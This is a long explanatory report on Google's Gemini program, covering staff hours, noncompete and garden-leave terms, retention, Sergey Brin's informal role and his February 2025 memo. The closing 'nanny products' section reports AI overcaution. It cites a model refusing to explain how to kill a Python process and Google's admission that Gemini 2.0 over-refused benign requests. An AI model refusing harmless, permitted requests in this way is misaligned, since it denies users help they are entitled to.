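# Working hours, noncompete agreements and staff retention in Google's Gemini program

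## Google's place in the AI race and the employment terms involved

Google's Gemini models compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and several other companies' models. Few people have the skills to build them. In 2025, journalists obtained a memo in which Google's cofounder Sergey Brin recommended a 60-hour week, and they reported on contract terms that keep some of the company's British researchers from joining rivals for months after they leave. Several of Gemini's best-known researchers left in 2026, while Google offered some of their colleagues extra pay to stay. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from leaked documents or anonymous employees, and Google disputes parts of it.

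### Gemini and the laboratory behind it

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks with many steps. The name also refers to Google's program to develop them. Google sells access to the models to developers and companies and builds them into its own products, including search. In August 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini chatbot app had passed 950 million monthly users. Pichai is Google's chief executive, and Hassabis was then handing over the running of its AI laboratory. The models come in several sizes. "Flash" models are smaller and cheaper to run, the flagships were for years labelled "Pro", and the versions of Gemini 4 are named after chemical elements.

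Google formed Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Gemini, in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis and two colleagues had founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain had developed within the company in California. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that Google merged the two because even it lacked the computing power for two projects at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time. Training with more computation tends to produce a more capable model, so two teams that share chips risk producing two weaker ones. Hassabis took charge of the merged laboratory, so he is not a neutral source. But chips were still short three years later. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a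 Reuters report that draws on interviews with seven people, cites one of them on tensions between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over the supply of Google's own AI chips.

The merger left the laboratory with two centers. Hassabis and much of the leadership work in London, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management in the reorganization of August 2026, works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a *Fortune* article by Nolan (2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that the company remained committed to London. An employee's location affects both working hours and contract terms. London is eight hours ahead of California, so a mid-morning meeting in California falls in the London evening. English courts will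 enforce a noncompete that they find reasonable, while California law voids nearly all of them.

### Gemini's standing against its rivals

Nolan recounts that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, threatened its search business. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and narrowed the gap over the next two years. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3, which briefly beat every rival model on the usual benchmarks, the sets of questions and tasks that developers use to compare models. OpenAI then declared a code red too. Lichtenberg reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen about 65% by the end of 2025, and credits Gemini 3 and a popular image generator.

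The lead was brief. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, then no Gemini model above the Flash class for more than seven months. Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos, in the spring. Brin, by then back at work on Gemini, urged hundreds of staff at an April meeting to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. By August Google had repeatedly delayed its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

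One DeepMind engineer said the trouble began in the summer of 2025. According to the engineer, Google was focused on defending its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding while rivals pulled ahead. A company spokesperson conceded to Nolan that Google needed to improve at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out many-step tasks by itself. If the engineer is right, the causes of the slide already existed when Gemini 3 took the lead.

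Google's recovery began on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which it offered at first only to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 27 October the firm announced a rebuilt index, which combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On this version Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The change of tests turned a tie into a seven-point gap, which is a good reason to read any such ranking loosely.

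Google then took first place. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 had scored the day before. Carbon, too, was open only to selected users. By the time Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. A week after that, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also passed Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google held first place for less than three weeks, and for much of that time the public could not use Carbon. Gemini 4 Neon later entered the index in third place with 61 points, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

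Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which ranks the models in a similar order. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Argon at 166, three points below the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and called this the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two models at the top of the index.

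Gemini does better in user votes. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Three Gemini 4 models took the first three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 warns that such votes record users' preferences, not absolute ability. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) are less favourable in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They tested the models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, and judged Neon an impressive but overrated improvement.

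At the start of December 2026, Gemini was therefore close behind Anthropic and OpenAI on tests of ability and ahead of both in popularity. Google was also releasing models far faster than in the spring. It counted three Gemini 4 models for November alone, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

Google's need for first place is less clear. Hill-Smith told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it because the company also has its own chips, a cloud business and widely used applications. Google's leaders still want the best model. Pichai told staff in August that the company was committed to being at the frontier, and Cai reports that the message of a staff meeting the next day was to reclaim the lead.

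### Notice, garden leave, noncompetes and shares

Several contract terms apply when a researcher leaves one laboratory for another, and an invented example shows how they interact. A researcher joins a London laboratory on 1 January 2024. Her employer grants her 400 shares, which vest over four years, 100 at the end of each year. Shares vest when they become the employee's own, which usually happens only while the employee stays. By 1 January 2026 she owns 200 shares, and on that day she resigns to join a competitor.

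Her contract requires a notice period of three months between her resignation and her last day as an employee. The laboratory does not want her near its current experiments, so it puts her on garden leave for those months. She remains an employee and draws her salary, but she does no work and may not start a job elsewhere. Her employment ends on 31 March, and she forfeits the 200 shares that have not vested. Her noncompete, which bars her from working for a competitor for six months, starts only when her employment ends.

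| Dates in 2026 | Her position | Pay from the old employer | Work she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 March | Employed, on garden leave | Full salary | None, for anyone |
| 1 April to 30 September | No longer employed, under a noncompete | Only if the contract provides for it | Any job except with a competitor |
| From 1 October | Free of both | None | Any job |

Press reports often combine the two periods and would describe her as having nine months of garden leave, or a nine-month noncompete. On garden leave she is still employed, so she is paid and owes her employer loyalty. Under the noncompete she could teach at a university, but she might have no pay at all. Some British contracts also subtract the time spent on garden leave from the noncompete, which would cut her six months to three and free her on 1 July. A news story that gives only the total doesn't show which months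 are paid or whether this deduction applies.

Her employer might have tried to keep her with a retention grant, extra cash or shares outside the normal pay cycle. If it had offered 300 more shares, vesting over the following two years, she would have forfeited 500 unvested shares instead of 200 by leaving. The competitor can offer pre-IPO equity, which is shares granted before a company's initial public offering (IPO), when it lists on a stock exchange. Such shares are hard to sell and may end up worthless, but if the company lists at five times the grant price, her stake is worth five times as much.

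Employees told Nolan that colleagues were hurrying into unlisted AI companies for this reason. Timing matters because a long wait between jobs can have a cost that salary does not cover. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading, according to a headline of 20 November 2026 that appears in Linford's *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026). A researcher who resigned from another company in March 2026 and had to wait nine months would have joined Anthropic after the listing.

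### Why a few hundred researchers matter so much

Companies go to this trouble because the staff involved are hard to replace. The general method of training a large model is published, but most of the details are not, because the leading laboratories have grown secretive about them. These details include which data to use and in what proportions, how to tell early that an expensive training run is going wrong, and which ideas look promising in a small model but fail in a large one. Much of this knowledge is in the memories of the people who have done the work, probably some hundreds at each leading laboratory. A confidentiality clause forbids them to hand over documents or trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments were a waste of time. That knowledge is valuable to a competitor short of chips, since every experiment it skips frees computing power for another.

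The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Delaying a researcher's move to a rival by six or twelve months therefore helps the employer, because the researcher arrives with older methods.

Google trained much of the industry it now competes with. Hassabis told *Fortune* editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell that about 90% of the modern AI industry rests on technology or discoveries from Google Brain and the original DeepMind, Lichtenberg reports. Pride may have inflated his estimate, but eight Google researchers did publish the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. All eight later left. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024, became a co-lead of Gemini and left again for OpenAI in June 2026.

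The effect of any single departure is much harder to establish. Gemini 4 Argon appeared eight weeks after the August reorganization and returned Google to the top three laboratories, but Nolan notes that Google was by its own account already training Gemini 4 at the start of August. The people who left that summer may well have helped to shape it, so its success does not show that the company can manage without them. If their absence does harm, the harm is more likely to appear in later models.

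## Sergey Brin's return to daily work on Gemini

Sergey Brin founded Google with Larry Page in 1998 and has held no executive post there since 2019. Yet by summer 2026, current and former employees were telling reporters that he helped decide what the Gemini teams worked on and which projects got computing power. People on those teams have a formal manager, but they also work in the same building as a cofounder who has views about their work. How much pressure he adds depends on what he does there and whether anyone can say no to him.

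### Retirement and return

Brin stepped down as president of Alphabet in December 2019. He remained a board member and, according to the consultancy Global Advisors, a controlling shareholder. He planned to study physics in cafés, but the pandemic closed them about a month later.

Brin described his return to students at Stanford University in December 2025, and Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) gives the full transcript. He said that at home he was "stewing", felt himself "spiraling" and thought he was losing his sharpness. Some months later, Google let a few employees back into its offices, and he began to go in occasionally. Over time he went in more often and spent more of his time on what later became Gemini. He said staying retired would have been a big mistake. He had given much the same account in May 2025, according to Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s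 Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025). In that interview, he also gave some of the credit to "a guy from OpenAI" and called the work some of the most fun he had ever had.

Brin says he first went back to work because retirement bored him, before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Press accounts tend to begin with ChatGPT, but the order of events matters in judging how far competition drove him. The launch seems to have changed what he did at Google, and Cai reports that he worked to motivate the staff after it. Brin may remember the events as simpler than they were, since he gave his account years later to friendly audiences.

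Brin had earlier put more weight on the technology when explaining his return. At a hackathon in March 2024, he told about 200 people that he had come out of retirement "because of the trajectory of AI" and that he absolutely wanted to build AGI, artificial general intelligence that would match people across most intellectual work. Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* reports both remarks. Heath's *Why Google’s co-founder left retirement to work on AI* described him as "back in the trenches" at Google.

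Although Brin had no job title, at the same event he also publicly discussed Gemini's image generator, which had embarrassed Google by depicting people as the wrong race. He conceded that the company had "definitely messed up" (Fortune, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, 2024) and blamed a lack of thorough testing.

### What he did in the office

In 2023, Brin came to the office three or four times a week, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He worked with researchers, held weekly discussions of new AI research and took part in some personnel decisions, including hiring. He later reportedly stepped in personally to persuade individual researchers to stay.

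It is less clear how much Brin programmed. Google's first technical paper on Gemini has nearly a thousand authors, and IT Services Circle's *Sergey Brin’s Role in Google’s Gemini AI Model and His Return* notes that he is listed among the core contributors. That listing does not show whether he wrote important code or contributed through discussions in meetings. The newsletter Savvymonk describes a more modest role in the years before 2026, saying he was more a presence than a leader, drifted between projects and occasionally made code requests. Brin told the Stanford students that the people Google now hires are much better qualified than he is, or was at their age. He probably helped the program more through his questions and the attention they received than through his code.

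At Stanford, Brin also explained what he thought had gone wrong. He said that after Google's researchers published the transformer, the company "didn't take it all that seriously" and did not invest enough in the computing power to scale it up. Google was also too scared to release chatbots to the public because they say dumb things, he said, while OpenAI took up the idea and developed it. He thought Google still had advantages in the AI chips it had been developing for about 12 years, its data centers, and the neural network research that Jeff Dean had built up inside Brin's old division, Google X. Brin recalled telling Dean to do whatever he wanted.

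Brin believes that Google lost its lead by hesitating, but when a student asked him about past mistakes, he warned against rushing. He had tried to sell Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, before it was cheap or polished enough. Outside expectations and costs then rose until he had to deliver by a certain date, ready or not. He advised the students to develop an idea fully before taking on that pressure. A flagship AI model with a public release date and several rivals seems to come with much the same pressure, and his remarks leave it unclear whether he would hurry its release or develop it fully first.

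### Power without a post

Alphabet's class A shares carry one vote each, its class B shares carry ten, and its class C shares carry none. Class B shares do not trade on the stock exchange and belong mostly to the founders. Alphabet's annual reports for 2022 to 2024 put Page and Brin's combined holding at slightly more than half of all votes, with roughly half of that belonging to Brin. The figure changes a little as the founders sell or give away stock. Brin is therefore a controlling shareholder only together with Page. If they vote the same way, they can choose the board, which appoints the chief executive.

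Since the August reorganization, Kavukcuoglu, as head of Google DeepMind, has reported only to Pichai, whereas he previously also reported to Hassabis, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Pichai reports to the board, and Brin is a member of it. But boards act collectively, and a single director has no formal authority to tell an engineer which experiment to run or to move chips from one team to another.

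Brin instead has "implicit power", according to one of Cai's sources, who said that he had used his standing as cofounder to push resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, where AI improves AI. He could do this without giving an order. If several teams wanted the same chips and Brin remarked that one of their projects looked important, the manager choosing between them would know that Brin and one other person can decide who employs the chief executive, and would be unlikely to treat the remark as just another opinion.

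Brin also uses versions of Gemini before their public release and can give feedback directly to the people building them, which few board members can do. He told the Stanford audience that he often talks to Gemini while driving, and that the version in his car was far better than the "ancient" one then open to the public. He asked them to wait a few weeks for the newer version.

Brin, whose authority over Gemini is informal, may also have influenced who runs it. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting the program in 2023, and over the following years Kavukcuoglu became its central figure. One source added that Kavukcuoglu, who now has formal authority over Gemini, had Brin's backing during his rise.

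### The push of April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Gemini was behind its competitors again, and it was weakest at coding. Brin had been telling key staff for some months that they needed to catch up to the frontier, and in April he went further.

The technology news site The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to help Gemini catch up with Anthropic's Claude at coding. Savvymonk, which relays the report, names the team's leader as Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer who had run pretraining for Gemini. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The team reports to both Kavukcuoglu and Brin. Savvymonk also writes that Brin is "personally leading" the group, which is hard to reconcile with Borgeaud's role unless Borgeaud manages the work while Brin sets its goal and protects it.

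In a memo that month, Brin also reportedly told staff that they urgently had to close the gap in agentic coding. Older coding assistants suggest the next few lines for a programmer to accept or delete, while an agent takes on a whole task, such as finding out why a training run slows down after six hours. It reads the relevant files, forms a guess, changes the code, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again.

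Two models that look nearly equal on short questions can differ greatly on long tasks, which are the work engineers would most like to hand over. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 78%. Real agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so the true figures will be higher.

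According to press reports of the April push, Brin also required Gemini's engineers to use Google's internal AI agents for complicated work, and a leaderboard ranked the engineers by how much they used them. A sensible argument for the requirement is that people who depend on a tool they build will run into its failures early, and each failure can become a test for the next version. Brin gave another reason in June, when he said that even the people who make Gemini don't know exactly where its abilities end. They can find out only by trying many things.

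The leaderboard is more doubtful because it measures how much engineers use agents, which is easy to inflate. To move up, an engineer can give an agent trivial jobs or leave it running on unneeded work, and both use chips that Google is short of. Engineers who would finish a task sooner by hand lose time by using an agent, at least until the agents improve. Checking the agents' work also takes time. Brin told the Stanford students that AI-written code sometimes contains a significant mistake, and that people are always supervising the models because the models are periodically dumb. Making everyone use agents may therefore have lengthened some working days at first, without shortening any.

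Brin took the message to a larger audience at a town hall in April, where, according to one of Cai's anonymous sources, he urged hundreds of employees to move faster. Two people, also anonymous, said that in recent months he had urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement and did not make him available for an interview.

Brin had already confirmed the general picture on 3 June, when he opened a Google DeepMind event at AGI House, a meeting place for AI developers in Silicon Valley. According to the summary in *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), which also includes a transcript, he called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team. He admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding and praised Gemini 3.5 Flash for its speed. He more or less apologized for having stayed away from such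 gatherings, saying it had been "a nose to the grindstone kind of time in AI" with basically no time for social visits.

The push did not produce quick results. Two of Cai's sources said that by August Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it still lagged in areas such as coding. The strike team had existed for about four months by then, which may be too short a time to judge it, since changes to the early stages of training reach users only when a new model is ready.

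### Why coding came first

At Stanford, Brin said that "better coding makes for better AI." He said companies like Google care so much about coding because they use AI for their own programming and even for ideas about algorithms.

According to this argument, a model that programs well helps its makers finish the next one sooner, because building a model is largely a programming job. Engineers write the software that cleans the training data, spreads the computation over thousands of chips, runs experiments and scores the results. If the next model programs better still, it speeds up the one after that by more. The first laboratory to benefit from this loop could increase its lead, and a laboratory that is a few months late might fall further behind however hard its staff work. This makes coding more urgent than, say, video generation, where a late start loses customers but does not slow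 down everything else.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for both a mild and an extreme version of this loop. In the mild version, AI does a growing share of the work and people direct it. Cai uses the extreme sense, meaning the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Brin's remarks at Stanford describe the mild version, which was already happening at Google. His ambitions go further. At AGI House he called self-improvement the key to AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he acknowledges that others would also require it to deal with the physical world.

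The argument is vulnerable because coding is only part of developing a model. Suppose that writing and fixing code takes 40% of the development time, and that agents make this part five times as fast. The 40% shrinks to 8%, and the project takes 68% as long as before. That is a large gain for any company in a race. But if the agents then double in speed, the total falls only to 64%, and even instant coding would leave 60%. That remaining time goes on waiting for chips to finish experiments, deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. Unless AI also helps with these, each turn of the loop saves less time than the one before.

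Google's shortage of chips makes this a practical objection. An engineer with an AI agent that can run around the clock can prepare ten experiments in the time one used to take, but then has to wait for chips to run them.

Brin told the students that over the last decade or so, algorithms had improved even faster than computing power. He compared this to calculating the motion of many bodies under one another's gravity, where better methods had gained more since the 1950s than faster computers had. He called chips "the dessert", after the main course and vegetables of algorithmic work. On this view, a model that can produce better training methods would get more out of the same chips, and so would help with the 60% as well. At AGI House he gave the example of asking a model to write a better training algorithm for neural networks, but he offered no figures on how often such algorithms hold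 up in experiments.

Even someone who doubted the self-improvement loop could have supported the decision to put coding first and approved the strike team. Brin noted at Stanford that coding has a lot of market value, and he told the AGI House audience that training a model on coding can also improve its mathematical reasoning, and vice versa. The loop matters more to the urgency of the push. If the leader's advantage compounds, every month of delay leaves a lab further behind, which makes it easier to justify asking people to work longer hours.

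### Desks in a kitchen

By September, Brin was working out of a converted microkitchen, one of the small snack areas in Google's offices, in the Gradient Canopy building in Mountain View, according to *Business Insider*, which interviewed eight current and former employees. Fischer (2026), in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*, a Brazilian account of the report, calls it an improvised command center, with desks for Brin and important members of the Gemini team. Kavukcuoglu works there too, and Google has put the teams responsible for Gemini's coding abilities nearby.

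*Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Returns to AI Research Frontline Now* (Somatirtha and Krishnan, 2026) relays the report, in which the employees also said that Brin took part in discussions and decisions about Gemini's development and the allocation of computing resources, and pushed for faster progress and a more start-up-like approach. This agrees with what Cai's source had said about resources a month earlier. The two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent accounts would be.

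The kitchen fits a view Brin had expressed at Stanford, that people work better together in person, but only up to a certain number. He said a hundred people in one place are fine and don't need to be in the same place as another hundred. When the head of the laboratory, the cofounder and the coding leads share a small room, they can settle in an afternoon what might otherwise take a week of meetings.

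Making decisions in person in Brin's kitchen also leaves people out, above all in London, where colleagues eight time zones away will usually hear about them afterwards. A source with direct knowledge told Cai that some London leaders had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction as Hassabis withdrew from the program and Kavukcuoglu moved to California. That shift began earlier, and Brin's kitchen did not cause it.

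### Obstacle remover or second chain of command

The case for Brin's role rests on problems described by people at Google. Four of Cai's sources blamed bureaucracy for the slow pace of releases. Two said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little capacity for areas that turned out to be critical, such as coding. Google declined to comment on these claims, although Pichai had told financial analysts in July that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve the chip shortage. As a founder, Brin is well suited to settling disagreements among project leaders. He belongs to no department and doesn't have to worry about promotion, and leaders who would otherwise fight for months may accept his decision. His evident enjoyment of the work probably helps too, since employees who have heard for two years that they are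 behind might welcome a billionaire who chooses to spend time with them in the office kitchen.

When Brin's host at AGI House said that many people attributed Gemini's progress to his return, Brin called this "a little bit exaggerated" and credited the team and its momentum. He was being modest, but the dates support him, because his presence alone cannot explain both the program's successes and its failures. He was in the office several days a week before the image generator failed in early 2024. He was also there when Gemini 3 took the lead in November 2025 and during the seven months of 2026 in which Google released no new flagship. The more intense push that began in April 2026 did come before the rapid releases of the autumn, but so did the August reorganization.

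The less favorable view is that Gemini now has two chains of command, only one of which is accountable to anyone. The strike team is the clearest case, because Borgeaud would have two superiors with different wishes if Kavukcuoglu wanted to save chips for the flagship and Brin wanted them for self-improvement. A researcher on an unrelated project who lost chips to coding after a conversation in Mountain View would not know whom to ask for them back. The worry has a basis in Google DeepMind's past, when some groups had unusual freedom to pursue research with no direct connection to Gemini, according to three of Cai's sources. After the August departures, some staff were anxious that commercial interests would crowd out such work.

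A Google spokesperson told Reuters in August that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. The spokesperson did not say who shapes those decisions before they reach him, and Google declined to comment on Brin's role in that.

No public account describes Brin and Kavukcuoglu giving conflicting orders. They share a room, one has reportedly backed the other's rise, and both wanted Gemini to improve at coding. On this evidence, Brin seems more like a very powerful adviser, whose advice the head of the laboratory mostly welcomes, than a second chain of command. The arrangement might look different under a head who disagreed with him.

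The complaint about accountability is stronger, and it would hold even if all of Brin's advice were good. An executive who assigns chips to the wrong project can be fired, but Brin has no job to lose, and no other group of shareholders can remove him from the board as long as Page votes with him. Quiroz-Gutierrez put his fortune at $247 billion in December 2025, and much of it is in Alphabet stock, so a failed Gemini would cost him more than it would cost anyone he works with. He therefore has a strong reason to want the program to succeed, but much less reason to notice how the pace affects an engineer with small children. In February 2025 he told the Gemini staff how many hours a week he thought they should work.

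## Brin's February 2025 memo calling for a 60-hour week

Brin posted the memo internally on the evening of Wednesday, 26 February 2025. He addressed it to the hundreds of Google DeepMind employees working on Gemini rather than to Google as a whole. The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025) first reported the memo and quoted a few passages. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* published the full text a day later. The memo is about 450 words long, with a short introduction and nine labelled points.

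In the introduction, Brin praised the laboratory's first two years and then warned that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Late in 2024, Pichai had also told employees that 2025 would be critical and that the company needed to move faster, according to audio quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. Brin went further by calling the race "final", and much of the memo depends on that word, because almost any measure that saves time is justified if the winner stays ahead for good.

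### Code

Brin first argued that code matters most. He expected AGI to come through "takeoff", in which AI improves itself, though probably with a lot of human help at first. He later made the same argument at Stanford and AGI House.

He added that Gemini had to work on Google's own "1p" (first-party) code, the software that Google writes for itself. Much of that software relies on tools and libraries that nobody outside the company uses. A model trained mainly on public code can therefore do well on public coding tests but poorly on Google's code, which would make it little help to the people building the next Gemini.

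Brin also wanted the Gemini staff to become the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world by using Google's own AI. The request spread beyond Gemini in July 2025, when executives at a company meeting pressed employees in general to use AI with more urgency, partly to cut costs, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Say Employees Have To 'Be More AI-Savvy'*. By the time of Brin's April 2026 memo on agentic coding, Gemini's engineers were reportedly required to use the agents.

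### Sixty hours

In the memo's second point, "Productivity", Brin wrote that in his experience about 60 hours a week is the "sweet spot". He said that some people work a lot more but can burn out or lose creativity, and that a number of people work less than 60 hours, with a small number doing the bare minimum. He called this last group unproductive and said it could be "highly demoralizing to everyone else".

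Brin gave no data to support the 60-hour figure. He also didn't say whether he meant that 60 hours produces the most work per week or the best work per hour, although his warning about burnout suggests that he was thinking of total output over a long period. Strictly speaking, he didn't recommend 60 hours, since the memo uses the word "recommend" only once, in the point about offices. But most employees would have taken a cofounder's opinion of the best working week as guidance.

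Press coverage made the passage sound stricter than it was. The Times left out "in my experience about", which turned a personal estimate into a flat statement. Xataka On told its readers that employees must work at least 60 hours and give up remote work. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, wrote that Brin was calling out those who work less than 60 hours, when his harsh words applied only to those doing the minimum. Ma's reading is understandable, because the memo mentioned both groups in the same sentence.

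Sixty hours a week is 12 hours a day over five days or 10 over six. Brin did not set out a daily schedule, and his advice to be in the office "at least" every weekday fits both. No report has described a Google policy, contract term or formal target that sets a 60-hour week.

### Offices and reporting lines

Under "Location", Brin argued that people communicate far better in the same room than by video. (The published text has "gve", probably a typo for GVC, Google Video Conference.) He wanted people working on the same thing to sit together, with as few reporting lines as possible between countries, cities and buildings. Under "Organization", the fourth point, he asked for clear responsibility and for groups with shared management and technical leadership. The Verge noted that the memo came from Brin, not Hassabis, who then ran the laboratory.

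Coming in every weekday was two days more than Google required. The company had called its San Francisco Bay Area staff back to the office three days a week from April 2022 (Bergen, 2022). In June 2023 it began enforcing the rule more strictly. Memos seen by CNBC described tracking employees' badges, confronting people who stayed away and counting attendance in performance reviews. The Times reported that Brin's memo did not change the official rule.

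Google tightened its office attendance policy over the rest of 2025, but mainly for people who had been exempt. In April some units told remote employees who lived near an office that their jobs could be at risk unless they came in three days a week. A Google spokesperson said these were individual teams' decisions, not a blanket policy, according to ITPro's *Google tells some remote workers to return to the office*. By June the requirement covered remote staff within 50 miles of an office and was due to take full effect by September, according to HR Katha's *Google steps up RTO with mandatory hybrid work schedule* (2025). Google also lets employees work from anywhere for a limited number of weeks, and Fortune (2025) reported in October that a single day away would now count as a full week of that allowance. The company still had no plans to change the three-day schedule, according to Tech.co's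 *Google Follows Microsoft with Harsher Remote Work Restrictions*.

The memo probably had little to do with most of these changes. Google had been moving in the same direction since 2023, and Amazon had already ordered its corporate staff back to the office five days a week. One change might be closer to what Brin wanted. According to Ma, Google said in August 2025 that some teams would have to come in more often, but did not specify which when *Fortune* asked. If the Gemini team was among them, Brin's advice to that team had become a rule.

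Later changes matched his advice about reporting lines more clearly. By August 2026 many of Gemini's leaders were together in Mountain View, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads the coding effort, had moved there from Britain. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that working on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both, a complaint Brin had made 18 months earlier.

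### Simplicity, excellence, speed and small experiments

The next four points concern the daily work of building models, and the press mostly passed over them.

Under "Simplicity", Brin told staff not to train a separate model where a prompt, a written instruction to an existing one, would do. His ideal was one recipe and one model for every use. He gave LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as an example of needless complexity. With LoRA, engineers customize a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original unchanged, which takes less computing power than retraining the whole model. One layer of a model might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA expresses the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, so engineers train only about 65,500 numbers, 0.4% as many. But somebody has to store and test every add-on,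 and probably redo it when the underlying model changes.

Under "Excellence", Brin asked that everything work properly, down to the dashboards and the messages in internal tools. Under "Speed", he complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of Python code on Borg, the system that distributes jobs across the machines in Google's data centers.

Faster tools might have given Brin more than an extra 20 hours a week would. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes changing a program and then waits 20 minutes for the result. She can do this 80 times in a 40-hour week and 120 times in a 60-hour week. If Google cut the wait to five minutes, she could do it 160 times in 40 hours. Real engineers do other things while they wait, so the gain would be smaller.

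The eighth point was to try many ideas in small experiments, then increase the scale and see whether the advantage grows. Brin thought that working too much at large scale led to minor tweaks, "overfitting to evals" and "checkpoint sniping". Evals are benchmarks and similar tests, and a team overfits to them when it improves the scores without improving the model much. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, and sniping presumably means choosing whichever copy happens to score best. If 20 copies are equally good and chance typically moves a score by one point, the best score will be nearly two points above the average through luck, even though the model hasn't improved.

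### "Nanny products"

Brin's last point was "No punting". To punt is to put off or avoid a task, as a chatbot does when it declines to answer or changes the subject. Brin wrote that Google could not keep building "nanny products", that its products were "overrun with filters and punts", and that the company needed to trust its users.

Brin did not name a specific filter or give an example. He may have wanted Gemini to stop refusing harmless requests, or he may have wanted weaker protection against harmful ones. The Verge leaned toward the second interpretation, describing him as seemingly pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails and mentioning that he had attended President Trump's inauguration with Pichai.

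Google's own engineers provide good evidence for the first reading. Researchers call the problem over-refusal, and *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing models, gives the example of a model that balks at "how to kill a Python process", which only means stopping a program. Google was expanding access to its Gemini 2.0 models in the month of the memo. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the next generation, its engineers acknowledge that the 2.0 models "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests" and explain that they trained the 2.5 models to do so less. They compared each model with its Gemini 1.5 predecessor:

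| Model | Helpfulness and following instructions | Policy violations, English text | Policy violations, questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | down 13.2% | down 12.7% | up 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up 13.6% | down 8.2% | up 6.4% |
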